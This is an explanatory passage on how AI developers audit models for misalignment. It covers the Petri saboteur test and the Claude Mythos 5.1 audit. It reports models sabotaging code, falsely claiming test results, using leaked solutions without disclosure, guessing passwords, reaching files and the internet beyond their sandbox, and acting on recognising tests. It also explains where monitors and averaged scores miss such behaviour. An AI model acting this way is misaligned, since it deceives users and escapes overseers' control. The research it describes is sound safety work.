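The judge's scores and summaries for individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage correctly, but Petri lost this evidence when it combined thousands of transcripts into one set of averages and one report.

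A few very bad transcripts have little effect on an average:

shift in the average = k(s − m) / N

Here k is the number of incriminating transcripts, s is their score, m is the score they would otherwise have had, and N is the total number of transcripts. In a hypothetical example, 15 of 2,100 transcripts score 9 out of 10 instead of 1, which raises the average by 15 × 8 / 2,100, or about 0.06. If scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, the difference between two models' averages has a standard error of about 0.05. A gap of 0.06 could therefore easily be chance, even though anyone who read the 15 transcripts would have little doubt that the model had misbehaved.

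The benign models made this worse because they were unusually erratic. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that many instances of vague misbehaviour obscured the few clear cases of sabotage. All three saboteurs would have stood out if the benign models had behaved as well as the ordinary Sonnet 4.5. But the benign models scored significantly worse than the ordinary Sonnet, so a threshold set at its score would probably have flagged all five models.

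Bowman found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. He could not have read all 2,100 in two hours, which would have left less than four seconds for each. One useful list ranked transcripts by "Unprompted Bizarre Behavior", a measure with no mention of sabotage. He also looked for further evidence before accepting a suspicion. For example, one benign model had written a false and misleading report while acting as a monitor, but he found no other clear sabotage by it.

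Bowman still missed some evidence. In one conversation, the auditor had a saboteur model continue a sentence outside its usual role as an assistant, and the model described a plan to insert vulnerabilities. Missing this did not affect the result, because Bowman had other evidence against the same model.

Treutlein and colleagues conclude that a person was necessary. The test shows this for their pipeline, but a better last stage might have done some of Bowman's work. Code could have given another model the 50 highest-scoring transcripts for each target, with instructions to look for repeated and deliberate sabotage. The hard part would be deciding that the benign model's false report was an isolated case. Without testing such a stage, it is hard to know how much of Bowman's contribution came from expert judgement and how much from going back to the transcripts.

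### How far the result extends

The saboteurs were easy to catch partly because they made no special effort to hide and also sabotaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to see the sabotage. The auditor could also read their private reasoning and prefill their answers, but these techniques might reveal less about a model that had acquired its goal in another way. Treutlein and colleagues don't think the result depended on these techniques, since Bowman also found harmful actions by all three saboteurs.

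If a model did slightly worse work on purpose, each mistake might look accidental, and only a comparison of its average performance across many tasks could reveal a pattern. Reading the worst transcripts would not help much. Treutlein and colleagues have not seen their agents do this kind of comparison well.

A model might also recognise the audit and behave well until it is released. The saboteurs did not do this reliably, so the test provides little evidence about models that do.

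The sample was also small. A method that caught only 37% of such saboteurs would still catch all three about 5% of the time. The only human auditor, Bowman, is a co-author of the study and an expert in this job. Another researcher with the same transcripts might have taken longer, missed the two less obvious saboteurs or accused the model that wrote the false report.

### The audit of Claude Mythos 5.1

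Developers describe their audits in system cards, the technical reports they publish with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, covers one model released under two names. Fable has extra safeguards against misuse, while Mythos is for approved users.

The behavioural audit follows the same plan as Petri, on a larger scale. An investigator model ran about 4,100 sessions based on about 2,100 scenarios, most of them written by hand. Some scenarios gave the target model a chance to misbehave, and others imitated routine work. A judge scored every transcript on several dozen qualities, including those that seemed irrelevant to the scenario.

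The investigator could give the target model real tools on an isolated computer and consult a library of information about AI safety and how Anthropic uses Claude. Some sessions also included copies of Anthropic's code or began from a record of real work by its staff. These resources should make a scenario more convincing, but the investigator still had to decide how to use them.

Other parts of the assessment gave the models less freedom. One test gave the target model coding tasks with the solution accidentally left in the files, and measured how often it used the solution without telling the user. Mythos 5.1 did so in 70.1% of the cases where it found the solution. Classifiers also checked samples of its training for cheating, false reports about its own work and misuse of passwords.

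| Part of the assessment | Set in advance | Left to language models | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural audit | Scenarios, available tools, qualities to score | The conversations and scores | Wrote most scenarios, read some transcripts |
| Review of training | The faults each classifier looks for | Whether an episode shows the fault | Noticed new faults, removed bad training tasks |
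| Review of activations | Transcripts already flagged as worrying | Where to look, how to group the findings | Reviewed the groups and flagged behaviours |
| Review of the draft report | The question and access to records | Which records to compare with the draft | Answered the criticisms, chose what to publish |

Anthropic warns that the audit's scores mean little in isolation because they depend on the mix of scenarios. They are mainly useful for comparing models. On the overall measure of misaligned behaviour, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 and better than its predecessor, Mythos 5. Comparing averages in this way is sensible, but the saboteur test shows that two models can have similar averages when only one shows clear evidence of sabotage.

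Claude Mythos 5 was both the judge and one of the two investigators (the other was a version of the same model trained only to be helpful). If Mythos 5 didn't recognise some kind of misbehaviour as a problem, it might fail to provoke that behaviour as an investigator and fail to penalise it as a judge. Anthropic checked for one obvious bias, leniency towards Claude, by telling models that Claude had written a transcript they were grading. Mythos 5.1 became more lenient by about 0.1 points out of 10, the first clear effect in any model since Opus 4.7. Anthropic would therefore need to watch for this bias if it made Mythos 5.1 the judge in a later audit.

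### Where interpretability comes in

The September audit used interpretability after the behavioural tests. An investigator based on Claude read transcripts that other monitoring had flagged, and used a natural language autoencoder to turn the target model's activations into descriptions. It looked for places where the activations suggested something the model had not written. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups. Most of the transcripts, and all of the activations in the published analysis, came from an early version of Mythos 5.1.

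In one transcript, the model had rewritten the computer opponent in a browser game and produced two possible strategies. It told the user that the second "wins decisively" in its tests. The model had no way to run code, so a careful reader could have caught the false claim from the transcript alone. The autoencoder described the passage as a made-up account of an experiment. This is some evidence from the activations that the model represented the claim as false when it made it, which would make the claim more than an ordinary mistake.

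In another example, the model spent a long simulated conversation supporting a user who had become dependent on it, and it repeatedly encouraged the user to turn to friends and a therapist. The autoencoder described the conversation as a graded exercise, although nobody had mentioned grading. An auditor reading only the model's answers would have seen good conduct and no sign that the model might have taken the conversation for a test.

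These descriptions need the same caution as those Karvonen and colleagues tested, which usually failed to connect a cause with a behaviour. Anthropic concluded that none of the patterns indicated a significant problem with the model's goals. The investigator started from flagged transcripts, so the method was better suited to explaining known incidents than to finding sabotage by a model whose behaviour looked normal.

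By November, Anthropic was using such readings for a broader measurement, the share of audit transcripts in which the model seems to treat the situation as a test and act on that belief. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) presents the models that replaced the 5.1 versions on 9 November, and their system card includes this measurement. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of the transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

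In a forum post, cheema complains that the card includes little or nothing about how, or how much, this awareness changes the model's behaviour. The direction of the effect is not obvious. A model might behave better because it has recognised a test, but the September review found cases in which the model apparently recognised a fake situation and took an unauthorised action anyway. Comparing behaviour on similar scenarios with and without signs of awareness would be a useful check, although scenarios that seem fake may differ in other ways too.

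### What people read and decide

In the September assessment, experts reviewed "hundreds of transcripts" by hand, while the investigators and other tests generated tens of thousands, so people read at most about 5% of them. The whole assessment took "many person-days", far more than Bowman's two hours.

The alignment assessment omits several details that matter in light of the saboteur test. It reports that researchers sampled the transcripts "by a variety of means", but not how many they chose at random and how many because of high scores. It also doesn't report how often readers disagreed with the judge. It doesn't describe a new test with planted saboteurs, so there is no published estimate of how many this larger audit would catch.

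Anthropic used another model, Claude Mythos 5, to look for omissions in the final report. It gave Mythos 5 a nearly finished draft and access to many of the company's internal discussions, including most of those about the assessment. Mythos 5 could send other agents to check particular points. It found the draft accurate but questioned what Anthropic had left out, including two other observations by outside testers and some known gaps in the audit.

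Anthropic published this review with a reply, saying that it needed permission to describe the two observations and considered them less worrying than the incident it had reported. The review addresses a weakness in Petri's summaries, because the reviewer could compare the report with other records. But the reviewer was also a Claude model, and people had chosen its question and decided how to respond.

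People also make the overall judgement about risk. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic described the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low". It attributed the change to recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, not to the audit's scores. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the November card, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees that the risk is still low. But he complains that such judgements remain "a function of vibes", because Anthropic collects a great deal of data without making clear which results would have changed the decision.

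### What the audit did not catch

Outside testers, not Anthropic's internal evaluations, discovered the incidents that led to the change. A separate, milder case involved Fable 5.1 itself. One tester gave the model access to a compiler outside its isolated environment, and in one of thousands of trials the model used it to read files it should not have been able to reach. The tester searched earlier records and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing, apparently without anyone noticing.

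Searching is much easier once people know what to look for. After four incidents in which Claude reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic scanned its transcripts in two stages. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts containing signs such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those in the second. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This fixed procedure could cover far more transcripts than people could read, but it searched for one known problem.

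Researchers also found a fault in Mythos 5.1's training by reading a few cases themselves. Some tasks showed the model a login screen without supplying a password, and training rewarded it for guessing one. The researchers built a separate, standard test, in which every Claude model they tried looked for or guessed passwords in every task. They then checked all the training tasks that involved operating a computer and found that about half rewarded cheating or left an easy way to do it.

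Some faults may be too rare for any of this. Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's use found Fable 5.1 working around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 responses. If a fault appeared independently in one in 10,000 audit sessions, the chance of seeing it at least once in 4,100 sessions would be

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)⁴¹⁰⁰ ≈ 34%

Even then, it would affect only one transcript and could easily go unnoticed in the averages. Anthropic considers this kind of testing inherently limited in its ability to detect very rare behaviour. It also lists more practical gaps, including conversations in languages other than English, very long tasks and situations where several models work together.

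### Testing on a company's own work

OpenAI has used real work to look for misbehaviour on a larger scale. It reports that in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Such tasks are more realistic than scenarios an auditor invents, and OpenAI can reuse them to test each new model. But they are less likely than handwritten seeds to include unusual temptations that have not yet come up in the company's work.

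OpenAI also monitors Astra after release whenever the model uses tools, which gives the company another chance to catch faults that earlier tests missed. However, OpenAI reports in its system card that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, and lists awareness of being tested as a limitation of its alignment evaluations.

Outsiders depend heavily on what companies choose to publish about these checks. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares Anthropic's system cards with others from OpenAI and Google. Simula examined how transparent and verifiable the documents were, but did not test the models.
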